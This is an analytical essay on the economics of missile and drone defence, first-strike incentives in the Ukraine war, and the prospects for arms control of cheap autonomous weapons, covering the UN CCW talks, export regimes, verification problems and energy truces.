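In 1983 President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles. Paul Nitze, his adviser on arms control, set out conditions for it in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. A defence had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost effective at the margin". Costlow quotes him as saying this meant that adding defence had to be cheap enough that the other side had no incentive to add offence.

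"At the margin" means that the test compares the cost of the next unit on each side and ignores past spending. A country that already owns its radars counts only the next interceptor, crew and launcher. In 1986 Nitze also included countermeasures in the attacker's costs, so a defence passes only if keeping it effective costs less than finding a way round it.

The Soviet reaction fitted his reasoning. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech includes a private record that Kenneth Dam, then deputy secretary of state, made a week later. Dam wrote that the Soviets were doing everything they could to argue that SDI would force them to build up their intercontinental missiles. They had an interest in saying so whether or not they meant it. Dam also admitted that the administration had trouble reconciling SDI with its wish for deep cuts in missiles.

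Costlow thinks the test has had far too much influence. It assumes that the adversary wants to spend more to beat the defence, can afford to, and doesn't already believe it can get through, although senior Russians say they can. The United States also buys many things that would fail the test. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost about $13 billion, and a weapon able to sink it would surely cost far less. And if a defence stopped ten North Korean warheads headed for American cities, no sensible person would object that the interceptors cost more than the missiles.

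Costlow is right that Nitze's test shouldn't be a veto. A city is worth more than any interceptor, and a $4 million missile can be worth firing at a drone. But Nitze was asking what the rival will do next. A defence can be well worth buying against North Korea and still lead Russia or China to build more missiles. The comparison with the carrier doesn't hold here, because nobody buys a carrier hoping the other side will give up building missiles.

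Nitze's test is still useful for new proposals. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, analyses Booz Allen Hamilton's plan to put 1,000 to 2,000 small interceptor satellites into orbit for $25 billion to hit missiles in the first minutes of flight. He finds the satellites too light to do the job. Even if they were heavier, only a few would be near any launch site at a given moment. An attacker could launch several missiles together, or first open a gap in the constellation with cheap ground-launched rockets. By this account, the system would struggle to meet any of Nitze's three conditions.

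The war in Ukraine has been an unplanned trial of the test against drones. Ukraine's interceptor drones easily passed the 1985 version, since each kill cost about $5,000 and a Shahed costs $35,000. By Nitze's reasoning, Russia should then have lost interest in building more. Launches did fall while Russia was changing over to jet-powered drones, but they had recovered by November 2026. Under the 1986 version, which counts countermeasures, the faster interceptors pass or fail depending on which price estimate is used. A defence that passes the test may do less to discourage an attacker who is already at war and willing to pay for each hit than to discourage a government drawing up a peacetime budget.

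### The strike on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine showed that cheap weapons could reach the kind of target that Cold War strategists wanted to keep safe. Operation Spiderweb, its truck-launched attack on parked Russian bombers, took about 18 months to plan and reached some air bases thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. Russia was using these bombers to launch cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, but some were also part of its nuclear forces.

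Ukraine's drone strike on Russian aircraft cost far less than the damage it did. Schneier (2025), in *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack*, compared 117 drones at an estimated $300 each, or $35,000 in total, with $7 billion of aircraft, which is a ratio of 200,000 to 1. Both figures need correcting. The $300 leaves out the trucks, the agents and a year and a half of work, and the $7 billion is based on Ukraine's claim that it hit 41 aircraft. If Ukraine destroyed a dozen bombers, the loss was about $2 billion, and if the operation cost $10 million, which is a guess, the ratio is 200 to 1. Russia would be in trouble even at that ratio, because it no longer builds most of these aircraft.

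The bombers were vulnerable mainly because they stood in the open. Schneier therefore went too far in asking why anyone would go on building such planes, as did a newspaper columnist he quoted, who compared spending on crewed weapons to spending on cavalry in the 1930s. Shelters for all 41 planes, at an assumed $5 million each, would have cost $205 million. That is nearly 6,000 times the price of the drones, so the shelters would fail Nitze's standard by a wide margin, but it is only 3 per cent of the claimed loss.

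Readers of Schneier's post argued about whether shelters would protect the bombers. One thought half an inch of steel would be enough. Another noted that an attacker hidden nearby could wait for the hangar doors to open, and a third suggested hanging plastic chains in the doorway, like those that keep butterflies in at the San Diego Zoo. One reader claimed that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arms, obliged Russia to park the bombers where satellites could see them. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, so the treaty is a weak justification for leaving them in the open.

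Russia's published doctrine names attacks on sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons, but Russia answered the strike with conventional missiles and drones. This was probably because the strike left its land-based missiles and submarines, which carry most of its deployed warheads, untouched, so its ability to retaliate had barely changed. Other countries might show less restraint. The columnist whom Schneier quoted asks what would stop Pakistan from doing the same to Indian air bases. India's arsenal is much smaller than Russia's, so losing a few aircraft would matter more.

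The strike also shows that a conventional campaign can damage nuclear forces without anyone intending a nuclear attack. A government that sees its bombers burning, or loses a large radar as the United States did in Qatar, can't tell straight away whether the enemy wants to stop cruise missiles or is preparing for something worse.

### The temptation to strike first

The effect on a crisis can be put in a simple formula. Suppose a war would cost a country *W* if it struck first and *V* if the other side did, and that it sees a probability *p* of the other side attacking. Waiting costs *p* × *V* on average, and striking costs *W* for certain. Striking first looks better if

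*p* > *W* / *V*

If a war would cost $100 billion after striking first and $125 billion after being struck, striking first has the lower expected cost only if a leader is more than 80 per cent sure that the other side is about to attack. If cheap drones could destroy most of the air force on the ground, raising the cost of being struck first to $200 billion, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent. The other side can make the same calculation, so each has reason to raise its estimate of the chance that the other will attack. The formula leaves out morality, allies and the hope that a crisis will pass, all of which make leaders more cautious than it suggests.

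An unfavourable exchange ratio can have opposite effects on stability, depending on what the cheap weapon can reach. Exposed aircraft lower the threshold for striking first because an aircraft destroyed on the ground can't retaliate, whereas exposed cities didn't lower it in the nuclear case because hitting them did nothing to prevent retaliation.

A drone's speed matters as much as its price. A Shahed takes more than five hours to fly from Iran to Israel, which is long enough to get most aircraft off the ground. In a surprise attack, slow drones are dangerous mainly when they are launched close to the target, as in Operation Spiderweb, or when the two countries are neighbours, like North and South Korea, another of the columnist's examples.

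Drones are hard to destroy before launch if their owner hides and scatters them, as American forces found in Yemen. A state that relies on such drones has little reason to fire them early for fear of losing them. This makes a crisis more stable, much as submarines do. A state that relies on a few crowded air bases has more reason to act early, because it could lose its aircraft on the ground. The most worrying pairing is a country with many drones facing one with many exposed aircraft, because the first could gain a lot from a surprise attack and the second knows it.

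Shelters reduce *V* without threatening anyone. Short-range interceptor drones do much the same, since they can't reach a neighbour's cities, although a factory that makes them could probably switch to making attack drones. Larger air defences are more ambiguous because they can also protect an attacking army, as Egypt's missile batteries did when its army attacked Israeli forces across the Suez Canal in 1973.

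### What happens when both sides build more

Garfinkel and Dafoe built a model to answer questions such as whether larger numbers of drones on both sides would help the attacker or the defender. They start with ground invasions. Suppose a border has ten sectors, at most 1,000 soldiers can usefully fight in each, and an attacker loses two soldiers for every defender there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker fills as many sectors as it can to the 1,000-soldier limit.

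| Soldiers on each side | Defenders in each sector | Sectors attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

The armies are equal in every row. As both grow, the attacker benefits at first because it has more soldiers to send through thinly held sectors, and the defender benefits later because it can hold every sector well. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds ten at random, the attacker has about nine that the defender missed. If each side finds 50, the attacker has about 25, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none.

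Their historical example is the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so its forces had to spread thinly across many beaches. Even then, one landing beach was so crowded that more troops would hardly have helped. With far larger armies on both sides, Germany could have held every likely beach.

Four conditions are enough to produce the pattern:

- a fully defended point stops nearly everything that attacks it
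- a rich enough defender can fully defend every point
- at lower spending, some points are poorly covered and the attacker can exploit them
- the attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere

Missile defence doesn't seem to meet the second condition. If *A* missiles face *D* interceptors, each with a kill probability *P*, and an undefended missile hits with probability *Q*, the expected number of hits is

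*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

If the defender fires one interceptor per missile, each interceptor has a 0.8 chance of a kill, and every missile that gets through hits the ship, then ten missiles produce two hits on average, 100 produce 20 and 1,000 produce 200. Equal growth on both sides therefore helps the attacker at every scale. To reverse this, the defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors around the ship, and the interceptors would get in one another's way long before they were that dense.

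Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might be different, because defending drones could hover around a target, coordinate closely and destroy several attackers each. They judge it plausible but far from certain that very large numbers would eventually favour the defence. Their shorter version for general readers, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), describes a hypothetical race that ends in swarms of billions. They also note that the result matters less if guns or area weapons do most of the defending.

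The drones now in use seem to work more like missiles. A Ukrainian interceptor can destroy only one attacker, and it doesn't hover round a power station waiting for one. In simulations by Clark and colleagues, where drones shoot and can survive, the number of defenders needed grows in proportion to the number of attackers. If both sides double, the same share survives, so the number of survivors doubles, at least for the 50 to 100 attackers they tested.

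In the ground model, the defender catches up because the model limits attackers to 1,000 per sector. That limit also has no real equivalent in the air. A cubic kilometre of sky has room for 125,000 drones spaced 20 metres apart, so attackers can keep concentrating drones on one target well beyond any number launched so far.

A whole country fits the pattern better than a single target does, because Russian operators can steer Shaheds round known defences and every extra gun team or interceptor crew closes a gap. Ukraine has added many crews, but the share of drones it stopped fell from 86 per cent in 2025 to 82 per cent in November 2026. Launches rose by about 40 per cent, so more drones got through. If drone defence follows Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, Ukraine is still on the part where growth helps the attacker. But the jets arrived in the same period, so the model can't be tested on these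 figures alone.

### Holding ground

The case that drones help the defender rests mainly on the land war in Ukraine. An attacker has to leave cover and cross open ground, while a defender can stay still and hide. Troops also have to gather for an assault, which attracts drones. Drone pilots don't reveal their position, whereas a soldier who fires a Javelin missile raises a cloud of dust that shows the next tank where to shoot. Drones can't easily occupy ground they have cleared, so troops still have to advance.

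The slow movement of the front fits this reading, though mines, artillery and shortages of trained infantry have also slowed both armies. If the reading is right, drones make conquest harder, and Jervis thought that peaceful states could feel safe when conquest is hard.

Davis rejects the whole argument about offence and defence. The mass effect he describes applies to troops holding a position as well as to those attacking one. He quotes the researcher Jack Watling, who said of the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, "I don't think it's a defense-offense issue." Azerbaijan attacked in that war and used drones to help it retake territory from Armenian forces that had little to stop the drones. The defender's advantage in Ukraine may therefore depend on both sides having plenty of drones.

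Analysts have drawn premature conclusions from weapon costs before. After the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours, many concluded that $20,000 missiles had made $500,000 tanks obsolete and returned the advantage to the defender, but closer study left the question open.

### Hitting things far away

The evidence that the attacker has the advantage is clearer at long range. Refineries and power stations can't move or hide, the defender has to protect all of them, and both Russia and Ukraine keep getting drones through defences that stop most of them. The exchange ratio matters directly here because the attacker can choose the least protected target every night.

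Long-range drones haven't won a war so far. Ukraine didn't surrender after its energy emergency, and Russia is still fighting despite drone strikes on its refineries. That record offers little encouragement to a leader hoping for a quick, easy victory. The greater danger is to arms-race stability, since each side can hurt the other and neither can make itself safe by building more weapons or defences.

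*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small force is then enough to deter an attack. They do worse when attack has a large advantage, though the wars tend to be small and quick. They do worst in the middle case, where deterrence takes heavy spending and the wars that still happen are large. The war between Ukraine and Russia, now in its fifth year and with enormous spending, looks a lot like this middle case, although one war can't confirm a model.

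### Weak states and armed groups

Cheap weapons also let states and armed groups with small economies pose larger threats. Davis points out that Ukraine has only the world's 57th-largest economy, yet one Ukrainian company makes over 30,000 drones a month. By comparison, the entire United States was making about 50,000 large artillery shells a month. The Houthis, with a far smaller economy, diverted most of the Red Sea's traffic. In *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, Black (2026) expects military AI to speed up the spread of weapons and strengthen armed groups, which could make relations between states less stable.

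The Houthis are a less typical armed group than they seem, because they govern territory and get weapons from Iran. Large states can also buy cheap drones, in far greater numbers. Russia has outbuilt Ukraine in long-range jets, and China could outbuild almost anyone. Weak states probably gain mainly by becoming more expensive to attack, which is good for stability. An armed group's gain is worse for stability, because a group that holds no cities has little to lose from retaliation.

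### Striking the launchers

A defender that can't afford to intercept drones and missiles has a reason to destroy them before launch. In Operation Spiderweb, for example, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers because each could fire cruise missiles again and again, and Ukraine didn't have enough interceptors to stop them all.

American and British forces attacked Houthi launchers in 2024 for a similar reason, and American and Israeli aircraft bombed Iranian launchers in 2026. All three cases occurred after fighting had begun, so they are good evidence that a bad ratio widens a war but weak evidence that it starts one. The war with Iran did begin with an American and Israeli attack, but the two governments had several other motives, including Iran's nuclear programme, and nobody can say how much the price of interceptors mattered.

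A shortage of interceptors may also create a slower pressure to attack before the balance gets worse. American Patriot stocks won't recover until about 2029, while Iran has reportedly already rebuilt its missiles and drones, so on stocks alone, waiting favours Iran. But President Trump was in no hurry to decide on new strikes, which suggests that the pressure was weaker than the stock figures imply, or that low stocks also make a government reluctant to start a war.

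## Arms control for cheap autonomous weapons

Governments that can't afford to shoot down each other's drones could agree to limit them instead, as the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear missiles. So far, no treaty covers cheap attack drones as a class, though the general laws of war apply to them, as do some export rules that governments wrote with bigger missiles in mind. The UN has hosted talks on autonomous weapons for 13 years, but they have produced no binding text.

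### The UN talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts incendiary weapons and bans blinding lasers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants the members to add rules on autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines these as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention.

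That definition leaves out most of the drones that Russia and Ukraine launch at each other, because Shaheds and ordinary FPV drones don't select their own targets. Drones that finish an attack after an operator has picked the target probably fall outside it too. It does cover the newer Russian designs that can find and strike a target with no operator. Even a strict treaty would therefore have added no new ban on most of the 2026 air war.

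On 5 September the expert group in Geneva agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. The experts' working draft would have banned autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. It also required human judgement and control, and testing in realistic conditions.

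The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports that draft but points out two gaps. The draft had no ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and it had dropped an earlier rule limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars, warships and missiles. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for a day. Without that rule, a weapon may mark the bus as a target while the soldiers are aboard and strike it after they have returned it.

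The lost rule would probably have let a defence shoot down incoming missiles and drones automatically, but barred an autonomous drone from choosing to attack a refinery or power station, which can be a military target only because of how it is used.

The convention held its Seventh Review Conference from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted the conference to open negotiations on a binding protocol. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and the United States and Russia both opposed a treaty mandate. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the subject.

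The members instead told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. In Deen (2026), *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says the negotiators avoided the word "negotiate" and dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" because Russia insisted. Russia had also blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates met informally all week and never adopted an agenda.

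The agreement to hold more talks is a small step, since the experts had already spent three years drafting. The Swiss ambassador who presided called it a "significant step forward", but the campaigner Beatrice Fihn describes it as putting the issue off for two more years in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Support for a treaty looks much stronger in the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority and aren't binding. In November 2025 a resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 2026 resolution had the support of 163 states, according to the title of the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Yet at the Geneva conference the same campaign counted only 98 states that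 supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Some of the other 65 may not have spoken there or may not belong to the convention. Others probably find it easier to vote for a statement of concern than for a binding rule.

The United States has been moving away from even the softer texts. It voted for a separate resolution on military uses of AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

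Supporters could also negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Rauf thinks this depends on what happens over the next two years. Opposing states could not block such a treaty, but they could refuse to join it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined either earlier treaty, and Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions heavily against each other.

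### An export regime for bigger missiles

The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead. It now has 35 members, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine. Members agree on a common list of goods to control, but each decides its own export licences. A member that breaks the guidelines faces no penalty.

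The list has two categories. Category I covers rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, roughly what a simple nuclear warhead would need. Members should nearly always refuse to sell these. Category II includes aircraft that can fly 300 kilometres with any smaller payload, and members judge each of these sales on its merits. A Shahed can fly up to eight times that distance but carries only a tenth of the 500 kilograms, so it falls into Category II.

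| Weapon | Range | Payload | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | 15–25 km | a few kg | Below both thresholds |
| Shahed-136 (Geran-2) | 1,000–2,500 km | 20–50 kg | Category II |
| Geran-5 | about 1,000 km | 90 kg | Category II |
| Magura V5 sea drone | 800 km | 250 kg | Not covered, because it is a boat |
| Sea Baby, later versions | 1,500 km | up to 2,000 kg | Not covered, because it is a boat |

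The Sea Baby naval drone has four times the payload and five times the range that define a Category I missile under the Missile Technology Control Regime, but the regime covers only systems that fly. The 500-kilogram payload threshold also made more sense when each missile was expensive. Ten Shaheds carrying 50 kilograms each deliver the same total for about $350,000.

In 2020 the United States went further and announced that it would treat large drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II, mainly to sell more of its own. Every Geran in service, including the jet-powered models, is slower than that.

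A more basic limitation is that the regime governs only exports by its members. Iran isn't a member, and it sold Russia both the drones and the means to make them. Russia now builds Gerans at home, which the regime does nothing to prevent. Until October 2023, a separate UN Security Council resolution required the Council's approval for Iran to sell such drones. The American, British and French governments said Russia was breaking it. Russia, which has a veto in the Council, denied this.

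### Engines, chips and cameras

If governments can't stop the sale of finished drones, they can try to stop the sale of parts. They have tried hard to keep parts from Russia since 2022, and the results vary by part.

Engines are the most promising target for controls because a long-range drone can't fly without one and few factories make them. The Shahed's piston engine is an Iranian company's copy of a German design for light aircraft. The Missile Technology Control Regime's list includes any small turbojet designed for drones that fly 300 kilometres or more, but China, which makes many of the cheap turbojets, is not a member. Russia buys Chinese turbojets that Ukraine can't get, so control of engine sales does work, but here it has held back Ukraine's fast interceptors.

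Chips are much harder to control. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, but Ukrainian analysts still found its civilian Jetson modules in Russian weapons in 2026. A module fits in an envelope, and smugglers need only a buyer in a third country. Controls raise the price, which matters more for cheaper drones. If smuggling triples the cost of a $100 computer board, the extra $200 is 40 per cent of the price of a $500 FPV drone but 0.6 per cent of the price of a $35,000 Shahed.

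Thermal cameras show the problem with setting a technical limit. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group of 42 states, applies looser rules to many cameras that take nine pictures a second or fewer, so that firefighters and builders can buy them. At nine pictures a second, an FPV drone flying at 60 km/h moves less than 2 metres between pictures, which is probably good enough to hit a parked truck at night.

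### Why drones are hard to count

Cold War arms control relied on counting weapons. Each side could see the other's missile silos from space, and inspectors could later check them in person. This approach fails for cheap drones in several ways.

Inspectors would have trouble deciding what to count, because the motors, batteries, cameras and satellite receivers in attack drones are also used in farm drones, model aircraft and phones. A warehouse full of these parts would not prove that anyone was building weapons. Only the explosive charge is clearly military, and soldiers can attach it the night before an attack.

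Finished weapons are also easy to hide. A Shahed fits in an ordinary truck or barn and needs no silo or runway. If China and the United States each agreed to cap their long-range attack drones at a million, and inspectors managed to count 95 per cent of them, which would be a remarkable success, they would still miss 50,000 drones in each country. That is nearly as many as Russia launched at Ukraine in 2025. Missing 5 per cent of the 700 nuclear missiles and bombers allowed under New START would leave 35 uncounted.

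Limits on autonomy are even harder to verify, because autonomy depends on software. The same hardware can wait for an operator's consent or strike without it, depending on one setting. A crew could show an inspector the version that requires consent and load the other an hour later. Checking for a radio link isn't a reliable test either, since an ordinary Shahed has none and a drone that has one may never use it.

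Finally, there are too many manufacturers to monitor. The Soviet Union and the United States each had a handful of missile plants, whereas hundreds of companies in Ukraine alone build FPV drones. A country could honestly declare every large factory and still not know what its small workshops produce.

Governments could agree to keep a person in control of each strike and to examine wreckage and flight logs after suspicious attacks. These examinations would catch some violations, but only after the harm was done, and the state that launched the drone would hold the best evidence.

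### Limits that might be worth having

Limits based on something visible from outside are more likely to work than a cap on numbers or a ban on a type of software.

The best precedent for limiting these weapons by range is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It defined a cruise missile as an uncrewed, self-propelled vehicle that uses wings to stay up for most of its flight, and it covered conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones. On a plain reading, Russia's Geran-2 and Ukraine's longest-range drones are such missiles. If the treaty had not collapsed in 2019, Russia and Ukraine, as successors to the Soviet Union, would both have broken it many thousands of times.

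INF inspectors could count missiles because they were large, expensive and few. Verifying a range limit on drones would depend mostly on flight tests and wreckage, and a bigger fuel tank can put a compliant drone over the limit. A limit would still make it harder for a government to openly deploy drones that exceed it.

A payload limit is easy to check on any one drone, but an attacker can easily get around it by sending more drones. The limit would mainly protect hardened targets such as bridges and bunkers, which many small charges may fail to destroy.

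**People as targets.** The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that can be triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. The ban would be simpler to apply than a general rule about human control, because a program that looks for people differs from one that looks for tanks. But an inspector would still have to read the software. The ICRC doubts that a machine could recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, and it fears that police forces and criminals would acquire such weapons too. The ban wouldn't protect soldiers from piloted FPV drones, which cause most of the drone casualties in Ukraine.

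**Sales to armed groups.** A limit on sales to armed groups is probably the easiest for large states to accept, since none of them wants such groups launching drones near its air bases. In 2005 the United States and Russia agreed to cooperate on keeping shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles away from them. FPV drones are harder to control because anyone can buy the parts, while few countries could make those missiles. Embargoes also fail when a state wants the group to have the weapons. The Security Council banned arms supplies to the Houthis in 2015, but they later closed much of the Red Sea to shipping.

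### Armed swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Some analysts would skip these partial limits and put armed swarms in the same class as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Zachary Kallenborn, an American specialist in drone warfare, made this case in a 2020 study for the US Air Force, *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* He limits his claim to armed, fully autonomous swarms, which he argues can grow to any size and can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar point about scale, arguing that one person could launch a million autonomous drones, while a thousand rifles need a thousand people to fire them.

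The arithmetic gives this some support. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Matching that would take 300,000 Shaheds and cost $10.5 billion, which is impractical. But killing people one at a time takes far less explosive. If 20 to 40 per cent of small drones hit, the reported rate for FPVs in Ukraine, 100,000 hits would take 250,000 to 500,000 drones, costing $125 million to $250 million at $500 each. Ukrainian companies were making that many drones every three to six weeks in 2025.

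That last figure is also the best reason for doubt, because Ukraine has millions of FPV drones and has caused nothing on the scale of Hiroshima with them. Each drone needs a pilot and flies only a few tens of kilometres, and its targets take cover. Autonomy would remove only the first of these limits. The deadliest single attack that Deen mentions, in Sudan, killed over 150 people according to a Sudanese official, which is far below the scale of a nuclear attack.

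Kallenborn's critics can also point out that a swarm does its harm gradually. Unlike a nuclear explosion, an attack by a swarm can be stopped partway through if the drones still accept orders. Drones with good target-recognition software might also kill fewer civilians than artillery does. Ten autonomous drones are not a weapon of mass destruction, and no obvious number turns them into one, so a treaty would have trouble setting a threshold for how many count.

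Calling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction carries risks. Nuclear states have sometimes hinted that they might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons, and the label could extend that threat to drone attacks. If states kept using swarms regularly, the label could also weaken the taboo on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The term is already loose in American criminal law, where it covers ordinary bombs and grenades.

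States could get much of the benefit without the label. In 2004 the Security Council required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and drones specially designed to deliver them, away from armed groups. It could impose a similar duty for autonomous anti-personnel drones. But the label might work best before such swarms become common. The CCW's members banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army depended on them, and the swarms in Ukraine are still very small.

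### A truce on targets

In 2026 the United States and several European governments tried a different kind of limit, under which Russia and Ukraine would keep their drones but stop using them against each other's energy systems. Verifying this limit requires little counting of drones and no factory inspections, because strikes on power stations are easy to see.

One such pause ran from 30 January to 1 February, after President Trump asked Russia for a week without strikes on the Ukrainian grid because of severe frost, according to RuNews24.ru's *Песков* (2026).

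High diesel prices prompted the next attempt. Ukrainian drones were hitting Russian refineries, fuel was expensive in the United States and congressional elections were close. On 14 September Trump announced that Russia and Ukraine had agreed "not to hit" each other's energy infrastructure. AsiaOne's *Zelenskiy says Ukraine will pause strikes on Russia* (2026) reports that Zelensky offered to halt strikes on Russian territory if allies could secure a genuine Russian promise to spare critical infrastructure.

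Zelensky wanted to protect more kinds of infrastructure than Trump did. Teraz.sk's *Zelenskyj navrhol dohodu o zastavení útokov na kritickú infraštruktúru* (2026) reports that he named ports, logistics networks, and stores of food and medicine, as well as energy plants, among Russia's daily targets. A halt to attacks on all of these would have covered much of Ukraine's transport.

Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the energy truce "a very good idea", according to Meduza's *Kremlin calls energy truce ‘a very good idea’* (2026), but Russia didn't commit to it. On 11 October Trump again announced a truce, declaring it effective immediately, according to Open Magazine's *Ukraine Backs Trump’s Energy Ceasefire Proposal, Seeks Details & Russian Commitment*. Russia struck Ukrainian energy sites heavily that night. The next day its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Zelensky "has not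 earned a respite on the battlefield".

The New Voice of Ukraine's *Kremlin rejects energy truce and 60-day election pause* (2026) describes a Russian military blogger's unusually frank explanation. The blogger said that Russia would lose its main leverage, built up over a long campaign, if it stopped striking power stations, and that hitting airfields and factories puts far less pressure on Ukraine.

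Later statements from Moscow differed on a truce. On 21 October Peskov said Russia needed peace and not a truce, according to RT's *Песков* (2026). In early November the Kremlin envoy Kirill Dmitriev said a truce was possible before the New Year if the sides agreed on conditions, according to DonPress' *Путин допустил энергетическое перемирие между россией и Украиной* (2026).

On 19 November the leaders of Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine called for a winter-long energy truce and a ceasefire in the Black Sea, as *Энергетическое перемирие* (2026) reports. The next day Lenta.ru's *В Госдуме высказались о предложении Европы по энергетическому перемирию на Украине* (2026) quoted Andrei Klimov, a senior member of the Russian parliament, saying that Russia should refuse. On 25 November the head of the European Commission was still asking Moscow to stop the strikes, according to The New Voice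 of Ukraine's *EU sets two conditions for Russia to demonstrate readiness for peace* (2026).

A truce on targets has weaknesses even when both sides want it. The Hitavada's *‘Ukraine will halt strikes if Russia spares critical infrastructure’* (2026) notes that earlier partial ceasefires collapsed within hours, with each side blaming the other. Jamming makes such disputes worse because a jammed drone can veer off course and hit a substation nobody aimed at. The attacker also keeps the drones it doesn't launch. If a third of Russia's roughly 6,000 drones a month go to energy targets, a three-month truce would leave it with 6,000 more to use on other targets during the truce or save for the spring.

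### Does a bad exchange ratio help or hurt?

A defender with a bad exchange ratio has a reason to prefer an agreement. This was part of the logic of the ABM Treaty. But the same ratio makes drones more valuable to the attacker, who therefore has more to lose by giving them up.

A simple comparison suggests that these two effects largely cancel. Suppose each government values damage to the enemy at half the weight of damage to itself. Suppose also that Russian drones do 60 units of damage to Ukraine each month, and Ukrainian drones do 20 to Russia. Without a truce, Ukraine suffers 60 to gain 10, so it wants the truce. Russia suffers 20 to gain 30, so it refuses. If defences on both sides let through twice as much damage, Russia suffers 40 to gain 60 and still refuses. If instead only Ukraine's strikes become twice as effective, Russia suffers 40 to gain 30 and should accept.

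On this account, a truce depends on how evenly the two sides can hurt each other, and the exchange ratio matters mainly when it differs between them. The events of 2026 fit reasonably well. The Kremlin spoke warmly of a truce in September, when Russian refineries were burning and the heating season hadn't begun, and refused in October, when winter was about to make Ukraine's grid a better target. But the Kremlin may never have meant to accept, as the Institute for the Study of War believes. The model also accounts only for damage, while Russia says it wants a settlement on its own terms.

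The diplomatic record outside the war is less encouraging. Lex International, which Fihn founded, names the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations on autonomous weapons, and all four build attack drones. The seven countries that asked for a treaty have far less at stake. The states most exposed to a neighbour's army have also moved away from limits. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines after deciding in 2025 that they might need the weapon. Mines are cheap, work without an operator and let a small army hold off a larger one, advantages that Ukraine would also claim for its drones.
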